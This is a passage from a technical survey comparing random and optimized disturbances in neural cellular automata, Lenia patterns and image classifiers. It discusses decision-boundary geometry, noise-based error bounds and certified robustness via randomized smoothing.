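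Two separately trained disturbances could also be combined. Adding the full matrices for a missing tail and missing legs, then subtracting one identity matrix, produced a lizard that lacked both but drifted vertically across the grid.

The matrix changed the whole lizard, while attackers making up 10% of the cells mostly failed to do so. However, the matrix acts on every living cell at every step and can write to the colour channels directly, whereas an attacker cell controls only itself. The matrix may have done better partly because of this greater access and partly because it is the same in every cell. The study did not test a random symmetric matrix at the same distance from the identity, which would have shown how much the training contributed.

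### Damage and attack on equal terms

These automata's survival after losing a large area can't be directly compared with their failure when 1% of their cells turn hostile, because the two tests differ in more than the number of cells affected. Damage happens once, and the automaton then has hundreds of steps to repair it, whereas attackers stay in place and respond to their surroundings at every step.

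Which of the two disturbances is larger depends on whether we count cells or cell-steps. Suppose a digit has 130 cells. Erasing half of them once affects 65 cells for one step each. An attack by one cell that stays for 200 steps involves far fewer cells, but that cell has up to 200 chances to act, which is about three times as many cell-steps.

A fair control would put other cells in the same places for the same 200 steps, where they could run an untrained network, hold fixed values or change at random. Randazzo and colleagues report no such control. The start of training came close to one because the attackers began with random weights, but the researchers do not report how many digits those untrained cells disrupted.

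The result of the digit attack is some evidence that training mattered. Cells that only disrupted communication would probably produce a variety of wrong answers, but the trained attackers produced eight, the answer their trainers had chosen. This evidence would be weaker if disrupted cells tended to settle on eight anyway, and a control would have shown whether they do.

Persistent random damage did much less harm to another classifying automaton. *MetaLearnNCA* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) describes a system in which one automaton classifies characters and a second writes a memory grid for it, based on a few labelled examples. The classifier can read this memory but cannot repair it. When Guichard and Nichele filled a circular patch covering about 6.4% of the grid with random noise, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. With two such patches, it fell to 81.8%.

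In that test, lasting random corruption of 6.4% of the grid lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, whereas trained attackers making up 1% of cells often changed the digit automaton's answer. This suggests that the attackers' behaviour mattered more than their presence. The comparison is not proof, because the two automata differ, the corrupted patches were contiguous, and some of the noise may have missed the character's strokes.

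A different experiment removes the problem of persistence by disturbing only the starting state. Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained an automaton to turn a picture of a space invader into a microbe and then into a rooster, which was supposed to stay. They then searched for harmful changes to the first picture. If x is the starting state, d is a change to it, and Φⁿ(x) is the state after n steps, their measure is

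κ = ‖d‖ − ‖Φⁿ(x + d) − Φⁿ(x)‖.

The first term is the size of the change, and the second is the size of its effect. A low κ means a small change has a large effect. The whole automaton is differentiable, so a program can follow the gradient of κ in either direction.

Minimizing κ produced starting pictures that look much like the original but destroy the rooster. Maximizing it produced large changes that left the rooster intact at step 96, although it deteriorated later. Richardson and colleagues did not compare these with random changes of equal size, but the two searches show that the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect, even when it happens only once. This automaton was trained with a little random noise but no damage, so we can't infer from this result how easily a similar search would defeat the regenerating lizard.

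### Why the lizard resisted

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells are easier to attack because they must respond to information from distant cells. For example, when a 1 becomes a 7, the cells in the lower stroke have to change their classification even though the pixels around them don't change. The lizard's cells never have to become part of anything else. If this is right, growing automata that have learned several pictures should be easier to attack, as the researchers suspect.

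Another possible explanation is that the digits were easier to take over because the attackers only had to select a behaviour the cells had already learned, since every digit cell can report an eight. The lizard attacks required a picture that the rule had never produced in training, and the lizard contains no red. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they cannot distinguish between the explanations.

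Richardson and colleagues provide some evidence about how far messages travel by changing one pixel of the starting picture at a time and counting how many pixels of the final picture changed. The effects spread further in automata trained with more steps between pictures. This fits the idea that a training task can make cells more or less sensitive to distant cells. But the two automata they show also differ in how much state each cell has, and the effects stayed mostly local in both.

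Another test comes from an automaton whose cells must relay messages all the time. Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Self-Organized Control*, trained a 32-by-32 grid to balance a pole on a moving cart. Eight input cells receive four measurements, two cells for each, and two output cells near the middle determine whether to push left or right. The researchers deleted each input cell in turn, while random damage and noise continued, and counted how many time steps the pole stayed up:

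| Deleted cell | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity of pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of the pair | 814 | 293 | 925 | 267 |
| Second of the pair | 815 | 168 | 54 | 103 |

The score was 740 with all eight inputs in place and the same kinds of damage and noise. Two cells receive the same pole-angle measurement, but deleting one had no clear effect, while deleting the other reduced the score to 54. The average score across all eight deletions was 430, so testing with one randomly deleted input would miss most of the danger. The researchers found the worst single deletion because they tried all eight.

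The timing of random damage also mattered. In tests without added noise, the pole stayed up for about 13,300 steps when there was no damage. This fell to about 2,600 when damage came right after every second input update, on average, which gave the grid at least 50 steps to repair itself before the next action. It fell further, to about 390, when damage could occur at any moment, even though damage was half as frequent. Part of this further drop may be due to training, in which all damage came right after an update.

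These results show that a system built on continuous messages can depend heavily on a few cells and on the time available for repair. They are less informative about false messages, because deleting an input only removes its measurement, while a trained attacker sends messages chosen to mislead.

An automaton that depends on distant messages is not necessarily fragile under random damage. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained automata to solve mazes, Sudoku puzzles and the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. One automaton, with about 10,000 weights, was trained on nine-by-nine mazes and then solved every test maze of 201 by 201 cells. Determining whether a cell lies on the right path in such a maze requires information that may have crossed hundreds of other cells.

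Etcheverry and colleagues erased the states in random circular patches of these large mazes after 6,000 steps, and the automaton repaired the path and finished. It needed about half as many cell updates when cells that were already confident of their answer updated less often. Random noise during use raised accuracy on all the benchmarks. The training had included noise, damage and sudden changes of target. The walls also stayed fixed throughout, so the cells could always work out the answer again from them. The pixels of a digit stay fixed in the same way, which may be why most digits recovered once the attackers were gone.

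Among the studies here, only Randazzo and colleagues and Richardson and colleagues optimized a disturbance against a trained automaton. The tests on the maze automaton, the pole balancer and the character classifier used only random disturbances, apart from the systematic deletion of inputs. Milite and colleagues also used only random disturbances in their block and noise tests. Spitznagel and Keuper combined random damage with random changes of digit or emoji.

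Spitznagel and Keuper's five-emoji automaton would be a good test of the two explanations. It can already switch between pictures, recovering 94 to 99.6% of the lost quality after a change of target. But every cell receives the code for the current target directly, so the change doesn't have to spread from cell to cell. Attackers could be trained to turn one emoji into another of the five, and then into a new picture. If they easily produced the second emoji but failed with the new picture, that would favour the explanation based on existing behaviour. If they failed with both, openness to distant messages would look more important.

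## Moving Lenia patterns under random and targeted disturbance

Tests of neural cellular automata can sample only a few of an enormous number of possible disturbances. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer was able to check every possible disturbance to the cells right next to a glider in the Game of Life. His results are a useful standard for judging tests of more complicated moving patterns, where researchers have to sample.

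### Every possible surrounding of a glider

Beer treats the dead cells that touch a glider's five live cells as part of the glider, because the glider keeps its form only if they are dead. Another 24 cells surround this figure, and each can be live or dead, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer placed each of them around a glider on an otherwise empty board, ran the game for one step, and checked whether a complete glider was still there, facing in any direction.

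Almost all surroundings are fatal to a glider. It alternates between two shapes, one of which survives 72,440 of the surroundings (0.43%) and the other 22,496 (0.13%). Beer calls the surroundings that a glider survives its cognitive domain, though the term doesn't imply that gliders think. It comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it for all the interactions a living system can undergo without losing its identity.

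These percentages give every surrounding equal weight, as if a coin flip decided the state of each of the 24 cells. About half the cells are then live, which is very crowded for the Game of Life. If each cell had only a 1% chance of being live, all 24 would be dead 79% of the time, and the glider would survive at least that often. Since the census gives the outcome for every surrounding, one can calculate the survival rate under any distribution of surroundings without running the game again.

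The survival rate also depends on when one checks. Beer let the 72,440 survivors of the first shape run without further interference. Only 4,458 were still gliders after two steps, and 2,241 lasted beyond ten. The shape therefore lasted beyond ten steps in about one in 7,500 of all surroundings, compared with one in 232 after a single step.

The first shape survives 72,440 surroundings for one step, and 43,008 of these (59%) reverse its direction of travel. Every surrounding that alters the glider without destroying it has live cells in at least two separate places. A disturbance in one place can therefore destroy a glider but can't turn it. For the same reason, when two gliders touch on an otherwise empty board and both survive, neither changes course.

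Checking every case quickly becomes impossible as the surroundings grow. The next ring has 32 cells, which brings the number of possible surroundings to 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, and Beer only sampled these.

### A continuous version of Life

Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019, is a cellular automaton whose cells hold any value from 0 to 1. At each step, every cell takes a weighted average u of the values around it. The weights, called the kernel, depend only on distance and often form rings. A growth function G then turns the average into an increase or a decrease:

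new value = old value + Δt · G(u), cut off at 0 and 1,

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1.

Here Δt is the size of a time step, μ is the average at which a cell grows fastest, and σ sets how far the average can be from μ before the cell shrinks. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.04, for example, a cell grows if its average lies between about 0.25 and 0.35 and shrinks otherwise. As in the Game of Life, a cell can die from having too little or too much around it. Empty space stays empty because its average is zero, which is too low for growth.

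Some Lenia rules support solitons, compact patterns that keep their form, often while moving. A moving soliton has to grow at the front as fast as it shrinks at the back, so a disturbance can easily make it vanish or grow without limit. The Orbium, Lenia's best-known counterpart to the glider, often breaks up when it hits an obstacle or another Orbium.

### Patterns trained among obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, used training to look for tougher moving patterns. They added obstacles to Lenia as a second type of cell that removes any matter entering its location. The pattern cannot sense an obstacle at a distance, so it can respond only to the deformation the obstacle causes.

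Each training run lasted 50 steps on a 256 by 256 cell grid. A program chose a target position and scattered eight round obstacles over one half of the grid. It then used gradient descent to adjust the rule and the starting pattern so that the matter would end up in a small disc at the target. The first targets were nearby, in the empty half. Later ones were further away, among the obstacles, and each attempt started from an earlier result that had come close to the new target.

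The test for survival was more demanding than the training. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) had set out the details in a preprint with the same title. A pattern survives a 2,000-step run if it meets three conditions:

- Its total mass at the end is above zero and below 6,400, about 10% of what the grid can hold.
- Its average mass in the last 500 steps is within a factor of two of its average in the first 500.
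- It forms a single body, with no piece too far from the rest for them to influence each other.

These conditions do not cover shape, speed or direction. A pattern that stopped moving or turned around could still pass.

In the basic test, each pattern went through 50 such runs with 24 obstacles of radius 10. Of these, 23 had random positions. The last was placed where the pattern would have been after 1,000 steps without obstacles, to make sure that the pattern hit something. Each obstacle covers about 314 neighbouring cells, so the disturbance is strongly correlated in space. It is only weakly selected, because the researchers used the pattern's path to place one obstacle but did not search for the most harmful positions.

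Ten independent searches produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern, of which 486 gave moving solitons. Of these solitons, 261 survived at least 48 of the 50 runs (a survival rate of at least 0.95), and Hamon and colleagues call them sensorimotor agents. For comparison, they tried 117,000 random combinations, which gave only 30 moving solitons, 20 of them with similarly high scores.

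The 261 patterns are probably variations on a much smaller number of discoveries. Two of the ten searches produced 183 of them, one produced none, and most patterns within a search descend from earlier ones. Training with obstacles still clearly helped. When Hamon and colleagues repeated the searches without obstacles, the resulting patterns moved faster but survived obstacles less often, even when compared at equal speed.

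### Forty-five further tests

The researchers then changed the conditions in nine ways, at five strengths each, and ran every pattern ten times at each of the 45 settings. They report most fully on the ten best patterns, which were the ones that moved fastest among obstacles after passing the basic test.

These ten averaged at least 90% survival at 38 of the 45 settings. They survived every run when only 20% of the cells updated at each step. They failed only one run with up to twice the usual number of obstacles, and that failure came at the usual number. Shrinking the patterns to 15% of their original size lowered survival to 90%, and the other four scales had no effect. Noise in the starting pattern never brought the average below 91%.

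The failures came from fast obstacles and from strong noise during the run. The table compares the ten best trained patterns with the ten best from random search and the ten best found by hand in earlier work on Lenia.

| Disturbance | Trained | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 still obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
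| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Noise on every cell, standard deviation 1.0 | 32% | 44% | 70% |
| Noise on every cell, standard deviation 1.4 | 3% | 18% | 56% |

The order of the three groups reverses between moving obstacles and noise. The noise test is a form of random local noise because it adds an independent random error to every cell's growth at every step until step 1,900. A standard deviation of 1 is large, given that the growth function only ranges from −1 to 1. Researchers who ran only this test would conclude that the hand-found patterns were the most robust, but they would rank the same patterns last if they used only moving obstacles. All three groups look equally good among still obstacles.

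Part of the reversal may come from differences in effective noise between rules. The program divides both growth and noise by a number T before adding them to the cell, and T can differ between rules, so the same nominal noise changes cells less at each step under a rule with a higher T. The ten scores within a group also varied widely at most of the noisy settings. The contrast at a standard deviation of 1.4 is too large for a few unusual patterns to explain, but differences in T might contribute to it.

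Selecting the ten best patterns also raises the reported scores. Hamon and colleagues ran the same tests on all 91 patterns whose average speed among obstacles was more than one cell per step. With obstacles moving two cells per step, this larger group survived 34% of runs, compared with 71% for the best ten.

### What a run of survivals can show

By the formula for repeated attempts, a pattern that fails in 5.8% of randomly drawn environments still has a 5% chance of surviving all 50 runs of the basic test. Surviving all 50 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%. If a pattern survives ten out of ten runs, the upper limit is about 26%.

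The threshold of 0.95 is even weaker, since a pattern can fail twice and still pass. Two failures in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. A pattern that failed in one environment out of ten would still have about an 11% chance of passing. With 486 candidates, a few of the 261 that passed may well have done so by luck.

In the further tests, a perfect average for the ten best patterns means 100 survivals in 100 runs, which limits their average failure rate to about 3%. But each pattern had only ten runs, so one could be considerably weaker than the rest.

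All these limits apply to environments drawn in the same way as in the test, so we can infer little from them about obstacles that somebody has arranged. Twenty-three obstacles on a grid of 65,536 cells can be arranged in roughly 10^88 ways. If one in a million of these arrangements were fatal, 50 random runs would almost certainly include none of them, even though there would be about 10^82 to find.

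Hamon and colleagues tested the patterns against walls, dead ends and other obstacles that people had drawn by hand. The patterns coped with most of them, but the researchers note that "some well-placed perturbations can lead to death or explosion", where explosion means growth without limit. They do not report how many attempts it took to find such a perturbation.

A program could search for such arrangements more systematically. The training method already calculates how a small change to the rule or the starting pattern affects the result 50 steps later. In principle, the same kind of calculation could show which way to shift an obstacle to do more harm. None of the 45 tests included such a search, so we know that some hand-made disturbances destroy the patterns, but not how robust the patterns are in the worst case.

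### Mapping where a blind spot does harm

Hiding a small part of the grid is a much simpler disturbance than a field of obstacles, and there are few enough positions to try them all. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, did this for four moving Lenia patterns, including the Orbium. Their blind spots remove information instead of matter. Cells leave the hidden region out of their weighted average and rescale the remaining weights:

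u = K ∗ (A · (1 − B)) / K ∗ (1 − B).

A is the grid of cell values, K is the kernel, and B is 1 for hidden cells and 0 for visible ones. The symbol ∗ means the weighted sum around each cell. If hidden cells make up a quarter of the total weight around a cell, each visible neighbour counts for a third more than usual.

The researchers first placed the four patterns in ten environments with large hidden regions. They started each pattern from the centre in 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed or trained them to do so. Cool and colleagues named this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. The kernel reaches beyond the pattern's edge, so the turn can begin before the pattern touches the hidden region. The Orbium lasted longest on average. The fourth, S1s, usually broke up when it first met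 a hidden region.

They then put a permanent blind spot of three by three cells at every nonzero cell of each pattern, one position at a time. A pattern counted as recovered once its cell values returned to their usual distribution for five steps in a row. This comparison does not include cell positions, so a recovered pattern can be anywhere and face in any direction.

The size of the blind spot was the same throughout, but the result depended heavily on its position:

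- The Orbium breaks up if the spot is at the centre of its leading edge or in part of its core. Spots just ahead of this region turn it, in some cases by nearly 180 degrees.
- S1s breaks up for most positions along its front.
- K4s has only a few fatal positions, which lie behind positions that turn it sharply. Its core and rear recover quickly.
- K6s has no position that makes it vanish, though some along its axis of symmetry make it explode or change into something else. It turns only slightly.

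A test with randomly placed blind spots would reduce each of these maps to a single survival rate. Someone who had the map could do far more damage with the same nine cells. The comparison separates the effect of position from that of size more cleanly than the obstacle tests do, but it may not separate position from duration. The formula suggests that the spot stays at one place on the grid. If so, much of a moving pattern's body passes over a spot at its front, but the pattern soon leaves behind a spot at its rear. Part of the front's greater sensitivity may therefore come from longer exposure.

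On these maps, the positions that cause the sharpest turns are next to those that the pattern cannot survive. The pattern turned sharply only when it took a long time to recover and became badly distorted in the process. Quick recoveries left its direction almost unchanged. Many long recoveries also ended with little change of direction, so distortion seems necessary for a sharp turn but doesn't guarantee one.

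Cool and colleagues explain this with a basin of attraction, the set of states from which a pattern returns to its usual form. A mild disturbance leaves the pattern deep inside the basin, and it soon recovers. A stronger one moves it close to the edge, so it takes longer to recover. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so nothing restores the pattern's old heading as it recovers. A disturbance that pushes the pattern out of the basin destroys it or turns it into something else.

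This explanation fits the maps, but the experiment did not measure how close any state was to the edge of its basin. Neighbouring positions on a pattern's body don't necessarily lead to neighbouring states. S1s also shows that many fatal positions aren't enough to produce useful turns. The study covers only four patterns and one size of blind spot. It never places two spots at once, which could be fatal even where each spot is harmless alone.

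### Survival on a different course

The survival tests for Lenia patterns mostly don't measure heading, so a pattern can pass them and still end up somewhere else. This matters if the pattern is supposed to reach a particular place. For the same reason, Krakovna and Kumar did not count the glider as an optimizing system.

A disturbance can also change a pattern's form and leave it stable. *Particle Lenia* is a variant of Lenia that replaces cells with freely moving particles. In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) let 200 particles settle from random starting positions in each of 100 runs. The runs reached several stable arrangements with different energies. At step 4,000, the researchers doubled every particle's horizontal coordinate. All 100 runs then settled at similar energies, in an arrangement known as a rotor.

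This stretch was large and affected every particle in the same way. Every run became stable again, but many did not return to their previous form, so how many survived depends on whether a new stable form counts as survival. Horibe and colleagues did not compare the stretch with random displacements of the same size, so their result doesn't show whether the coordination made it more or less disruptive.

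Hamon and colleagues deliberately led their patterns off course by adding a third type of cell that attracts the pattern's matter. They moved a disc of these cells across the grid, and the pattern followed it and could still survive collisions with obstacles. When they removed the disc, the pattern went back to its normal behaviour.

The researchers had to search for a suitable attraction. They generated random rules, kept those under which a test pattern ended up at the moving disc, and chose by hand the ones that disturbed the pattern least. The chosen rule also worked on some other patterns but made others unstable. Even patterns that followed the disc sometimes broke up, exploded or produced a second pattern because of the added attraction. This was a demonstration on selected cases, with no success rate to compare with the 95% of the basic test.

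Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained a neural network to steer patterns without any new type of cell. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network through rewards for its actions. The network receives the last four states of the grid and can then add matter to a disc with a radius of five cells, remove matter from it, or do nothing. Adding or removing matter changes each cell in the disc by 0.3.

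The first version of this controller, called CARL, learned to create solitons from random starting states. Its reward depended on keeping the total mass near a target, with a penalty for each intervention. The solution with the smallest penalty was often a pattern that maintained itself. After 150 steps, the researchers stopped all interventions, let Lenia run for another 5,000 steps, and checked whether a compact pattern remained.

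CARL created solitons more often than several simpler methods, including random actions and no action. It also did better than methods that added or removed matter according to the same mass target but did not learn where to do so. This suggests that where CARL acted mattered, as well as how much matter it added or removed. The methods may have taken different numbers of actions, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of location.

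A second version learned to turn existing solitons towards a given direction. Cvjetko and colleagues scored it by the cosine of the angle between the solitons' actual and desired directions, averaged over 200 steps. A score of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 no alignment on average. The controller scored 0.91 on the patterns and directions used in training, about what a constant 25-degree error would give. It also scored 0.91 on new patterns, but 0.81 on new directions and 0.76 when both were new.

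The steering experiment did not test random actions, but they would score zero on average. In each condition, the desired directions were spread evenly over two opposite quarters of the circle, so actions chosen without regard to the desired direction are as likely to push the pattern the wrong way as the right way. The high scores therefore show that the controller selected its actions for their effect on direction.

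This reasoning cannot establish the survival rate under random actions. Cvjetko and colleagues rewarded the steering controller for keeping the pattern's mass close to its starting value, which discouraged destructive actions. They do not report how many patterns broke up during steering, or how many would have broken up under the same number of random changes, so it is unclear whether the controller's actions were safer than random ones as well as better aimed.

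The blind-spot maps might suggest that turning a Lenia pattern sharply risks destroying it. CARL has an advantage over a fixed blind spot because it can react to the pattern's response and spread its influence over several small actions. It can also choose a new place to act at every step, unlike the trained attacker cells that took over the handwritten digits. But the two Lenia studies used different disturbances, and Cvjetko and colleagues did not measure how distorted the patterns became, so their results don't show whether small, well-timed actions keep a pattern out of the dangerous states or get it through them safely.

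In a final demonstration, people guided solitons through mazes by changing the desired direction while CARL chose the actions. CARL was trained without walls or changing goals, but it could still redirect a soliton several times in one run without destroying its shape. Some solitons broke up or exploded when they hit a wall, and CARL generally could not restore a pattern once it had lost its shape.

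## Image classifiers under random noise, worst-case noise and natural shift

The blind-spot maps of Lenia patterns show that hiding nine cells can be harmless in one place and fatal in another, but they give no general rule for how large the difference is. Researchers have found such a rule for image classifiers, which are trained functions that take a picture and return a label such as "cauliflower". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, so we can treat it as a point in a space with d = 150,528 dimensions. A disturbance moves the picture to another point, and the distance between the two points is a common measure of size for random noise and deliberate attacks.

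### The distance to the decision boundary

The points where the label switches form the classifier's decision boundary. The distance from a picture x to the boundary is the length of the shortest change r that gives it a different label:

D(x) = min ‖r‖ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

No change shorter than D can alter the label, so D expresses the worst-case robustness of that one picture as a budget.

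A classifier can be perfectly accurate even though every picture lies very close to its decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with grey pictures that each contain one line. Every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A classifier that adds up the pixel values labels every picture correctly without detecting the line's direction. Darkening every pixel of a vertical-line picture by slightly more than a changes its label, as does brightening a horizontal-line picture by the same amount.

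Independent noise would have to be far stronger, because its random increases and decreases mostly cancel out in the sum. In a picture of 224 by 224 grey pixels, the noise must change a typical pixel by about 224 times *a*. The most harmful disturbance for this classifier is a slight change in overall brightness, which could come from fading daylight or from an attacker.

### Random directions and random subspaces

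The same reasoning applies to any linear classifier, which chooses between two labels by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Here w is a list of d fixed weights, and w·x multiplies each number in the picture by its weight and adds the results. The fastest way to change f is to move x parallel to w, so the distance to the boundary is D = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

Suppose we instead pick a random direction and move along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. If θ is the angle between this direction and w, the required distance is

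t = D / |cos θ|.

A random direction is equally likely to point any way in the d-dimensional space, so cos²θ averages 1/d. |cos θ| is therefore typically around 1/√d, and t is around √d times D. With d = 150,528, √d is about 388.

The distance required varies a lot around this figure, depending on the direction. It is more than about 575 times D for half of all directions and less than about 198 times D for one in twenty.

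Suppose D is 1 for a picture in which each number runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could spread a change of length 1 evenly over the picture and alter each number by only 1/388, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Random noise of length 388 would alter a typical number by about 1, enough to erase the picture.

Random noise of the size allowed to the attacker would be useless as a test, because noise with a typical length of D changes the label with a probability of about 1 in 10^32,690.

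*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) describes semi-random noise, which lies between these extremes. First, m directions are chosen at random. An attacker then looks for the shortest combination of them that changes the classifier's decision. For a linear classifier, this combination lies along the projection of w onto the span of the m directions. The projection's squared length is on average m/d of that of w, so the shortest change that succeeds is about √(d/m) times D.

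Even limited control over the perturbation therefore removes most of the protection. If the attacker controls ten random directions, the factor drops from 388 to about 123. If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, or about 1,505 random directions, it drops to 10.

### When the boundary is curved

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. A random direction usually meets the boundary far from the picture, where the curvature may make the distance longer or shorter than it would be with a flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the square-root rule still holds approximately if the curvature is small enough.

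They measure curvature with balls. At each point on the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that fits on one side and touches the boundary there, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere along the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The condition is

κ · Dₖ ≤ (0.2 / ζ) · (m / d),

where Dₖ is the distance to the boundary with class k, and ζ is a factor that approaches 1 as m grows. The condition applies to every class whose boundary is reasonably close. When it holds and m is large, the shortest harmful change in the subspace is very likely to be between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · D.

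When m is 1% of d, the condition requires every ball to have a radius at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For purely random noise, where m is 1, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so networks that violate it could still follow the rule.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, including two trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 1,000 pictures per network, they searched for the shortest harmful change in the whole space and in random subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The measured ratios averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. Ratios for individual pictures varied more, especially on the smaller datasets.

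There is less evidence for purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues showed a photograph of a cauliflower that the network classified as an artichoke only after they added clearly visible noise. They also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. The curvature they estimated from one set of slices satisfied the condition for m equal to 0.1% of d.

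They also tried a nonrandom subspace, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many positions and sizes. One combination, too faint to see, made a network label a picture "pineapple". An attacker can thus succeed even when restricted to a small set of highly structured patterns.

### Errors under noise as a warning

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that random noise is a more informative test than it seems. By the same geometry, if large random noise causes even occasional errors, the decision boundary must be close to the original image.

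Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in a picture, and a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. The distance to the boundary is then exactly

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below −2.33 in 1% of cases.

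Ford and colleagues give an example using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a picture a distance of 5.54. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

They then checked whether neural networks behave similarly. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. This method repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Most pictures fell close to the line the formula predicts. The measured distances are upper limits on the true distances, since a better search might find closer errors.

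The prediction can be wrong, as it was for one photograph of a panda. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. A search for poodle errors found one at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the formula's prediction for poodles.

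A related theorem covers the noisy copies of a picture instead of the clean original, and it holds for every classifier, however curved its boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified and μ is below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, this distance is 0.23.

The theorem makes a survival rate more informative here than in the Game of Life or Lenia, where a high rate puts no limit on what a searcher can do. The theorem also implies that, to raise the median distance from 0.23 to 1 with the same noise, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10^23, which is too low for any random test to confirm.

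If noise errors and adversarial errors are closely linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy pictures, and networks given adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes and teaches the network to withstand them. Both methods improved robustness to random noise and to small attacks. Noise training helped more with noise, and adversarial training helped more with attacks and blur.

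Neither method helped with everything. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one only 55.3%. Both methods also made fog more harmful. On MNIST digits, an adversarially trained network withstood small attacks better but did no better under noise, because its boundary did not fit the flat model.

Random noise was still useful for exposing defences that did not work. Several published defences made errors harder for a gradient-based search to find but did not remove them. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple random test would have raised doubts about them.

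Robustness to noise can be narrow, as an accidental finding shows. A network trained on noisy ImageNet pictures was 57% accurate under severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the same kind of noisy pictures came from compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network.

### From noise to a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random noise as part of the classifier. Its method, randomized smoothing, turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture x, g adds fresh Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

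Let p be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every change to the picture shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This worst-case guarantee covers every change within that radius, including any chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the network.

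The proof assumes the least favourable base classifier. If we know only that f returned label A for a share p of the noisy copies around the original picture, and an attacker moves the picture by δ, the least favourable f is the one that returns A least often around the new position. We can find it by ranking all points by how likely they are under the old noise relative to the new noise. This f returns A for only the highest-ranked points, which together account for a share p of the old noisy copies. For Gaussian noise, a point's rank depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the least favourable classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ.

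For this classifier, the share of copies with label A falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 1 reduces A's share from 99% to about 63%, so A still wins. A change of length 1.2 reduces it to about 47%, so A could lose. At the radius R, A's share is 50%.

R is also the largest radius anyone can prove from p alone, because the linear classifier in the proof fails just beyond it. The formula matches the one for errors under noise, with μ = 1 − p. Ford and colleagues could use it only as an approximation for neural networks, but smoothing changes the classifier so that the same distance becomes a guaranteed minimum.

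Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 ImageNet pictures. The guaranteed accuracy in the table is the share of pictures that the method labelled correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius requires stronger noise, which also makes ordinary pictures harder to classify. A network of the same design without smoothing reaches about 76% accuracy.

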